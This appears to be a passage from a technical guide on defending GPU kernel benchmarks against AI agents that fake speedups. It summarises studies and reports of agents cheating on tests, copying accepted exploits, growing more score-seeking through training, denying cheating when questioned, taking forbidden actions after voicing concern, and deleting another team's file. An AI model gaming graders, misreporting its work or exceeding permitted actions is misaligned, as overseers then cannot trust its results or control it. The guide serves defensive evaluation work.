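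Patching seems most likely to converge when a repair removes something that many exploits need, such as access to the reference output. Banning one function name mostly encourages a search for another. KernelBench was also an easier case than Terminal Bench because all its tasks share one small harness. After the last repair, developers should attack the harness again with a stronger model that is given its scores, and should count any false speedup above the measurement noise as a success. This is affordable, since the study's model fees cost about $5,000, including all its comparisons, and the main KernelBench experiments took about two days on eight H200 GPUs.

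### Choosing the model

The model that writes the candidates affects how often exploits reach the harness. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the tracker's rates as 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

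These rates don't carry over directly to kernels. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. That serious failure has little to do with falsifying a speedup. The ranking is a reason to try certain models first, but developers still need to measure those models' exploit rates on their own tasks.

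Even the lowest rate is too high to rely on when a search keeps the best of thousands of candidates. Let h be the share of candidates that are exploits and c the share of exploits that the harness stops. If candidates are independent, the probability that at least one exploit gets through in N attempts is

1 − (1 − h(1 − c))^N.

The table applies Gray Swan's rates to 4,000 attempts and a harness that stops 99% of exploits.

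| Model | Cheating rate | Exploits attempted | Exploits that get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 32 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 164 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 320 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 2,512 | 25 | more than 99.9% |

The expected number of exploits that get through is Nh(1 − c). Using a better model to cut h by a factor of ten therefore helps as much as using a better harness to raise c from 90% to 99%.

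### Agents copy accepted exploits

The cheating rate also depends on what the model is shown. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, so a correct program always failed and an agent could pass only by cheating. Every prompt included instructions not to cheat, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task.

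Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A search archive is very similar to this shared record. Labeling an exploit as rejected doesn't make it safe to show to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. This is a good reason to remove exploits from the archive rather than just mark them, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removal stops the spread.

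Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Starting each task in a new conversation is therefore an easy precaution.

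The results probably overstate the danger in a kernel search. Honest agents had no way to pass, whereas an agent that writes kernels can usually make some honest progress. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. But another team found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is not enough to rank developers.

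Developers can also use deliberately impossible tasks outside the laboratory by adding to the search a few kernel tasks whose expected output is wrong. Any candidate that passes one must be an exploit, so the pass rate on these tasks is a direct estimate of how often the chosen model cheats.

### Training a model on the score

When a search uses reinforcement learning, a flaw in the harness may also change the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether such training teaches a model to aim for high scores from the program that grades its answers. This is hard to tell from ordinary behavior, because a model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do the task well act the same whenever the grader rewards good work.

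Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the claims. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

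A model that follows its developers should break the promise less often when it believes the grader rewards completion than when it believes the grader rewards honesty. The late version did the opposite, breaking it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Deliberately training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 versions had no safety training, so their results don't show how the released model behaves. On coding tasks, the trend also varied from one test to another.

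Anyone training a model to write kernels should harden the evaluation code before training starts. Fixing a bug later corrects the scores, but the model may already have learned to look for whatever the grader accepts.

### What instructions achieve

Telling a model not to cheat is worthwhile but a weak defense. All of Vaid's agents had clear instructions, and most still copied an accepted cheat. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Questioning a model afterward is therefore no substitute for reading its code. Some of the models knew the rules: GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every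 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The wording around a rule can matter more than the rule itself. When Vaid added one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A good prompt therefore includes the real goal, notice that hidden tests will follow, and an acceptable way for the agent to report that it found no improvement. Clear rules also make it much easier to decide later whether a shortcut was legitimate.

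### What to publish

Outsiders caught the false gains of the AI CUDA Engineer because Sakana had published its kernels. A claim about automatically discovered speedups should come with the following:

- the code of the kernels, the baseline and the harness, in the exact versions that produced the results;
- every running time in milliseconds, including the warm-up runs, which can reveal a kernel that saves its answer;
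- the median and the full list of speedups over all tasks, with a separate count of the tasks that the system failed;
- the exact GPU model, its clock settings, and the versions of the driver and libraries, since Wafer's 104-fold kernel passed under one software version and crashed under another;
- the number of candidates tried on each task;
- the failed and rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection;
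- a dated list of corrections that says which figures changed.

*SOL-ExecBench* meets only part of this standard. NVIDIA released the tasks and the harness but keeps its optimized baselines private, so outsiders can time a kernel but can't score it against those baselines.

Tests need to stay hidden only while the search is running, so developers can still make them public afterward. At the start, developers can publish the program that generates the tests, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret seed. Once they release the seed, anyone can recreate the tests and confirm that the developers didn't pick them to suit the winner. Rejected candidates belong in a separate download from accepted ones, so that people who train models on the good kernels don't include the exploits by accident.
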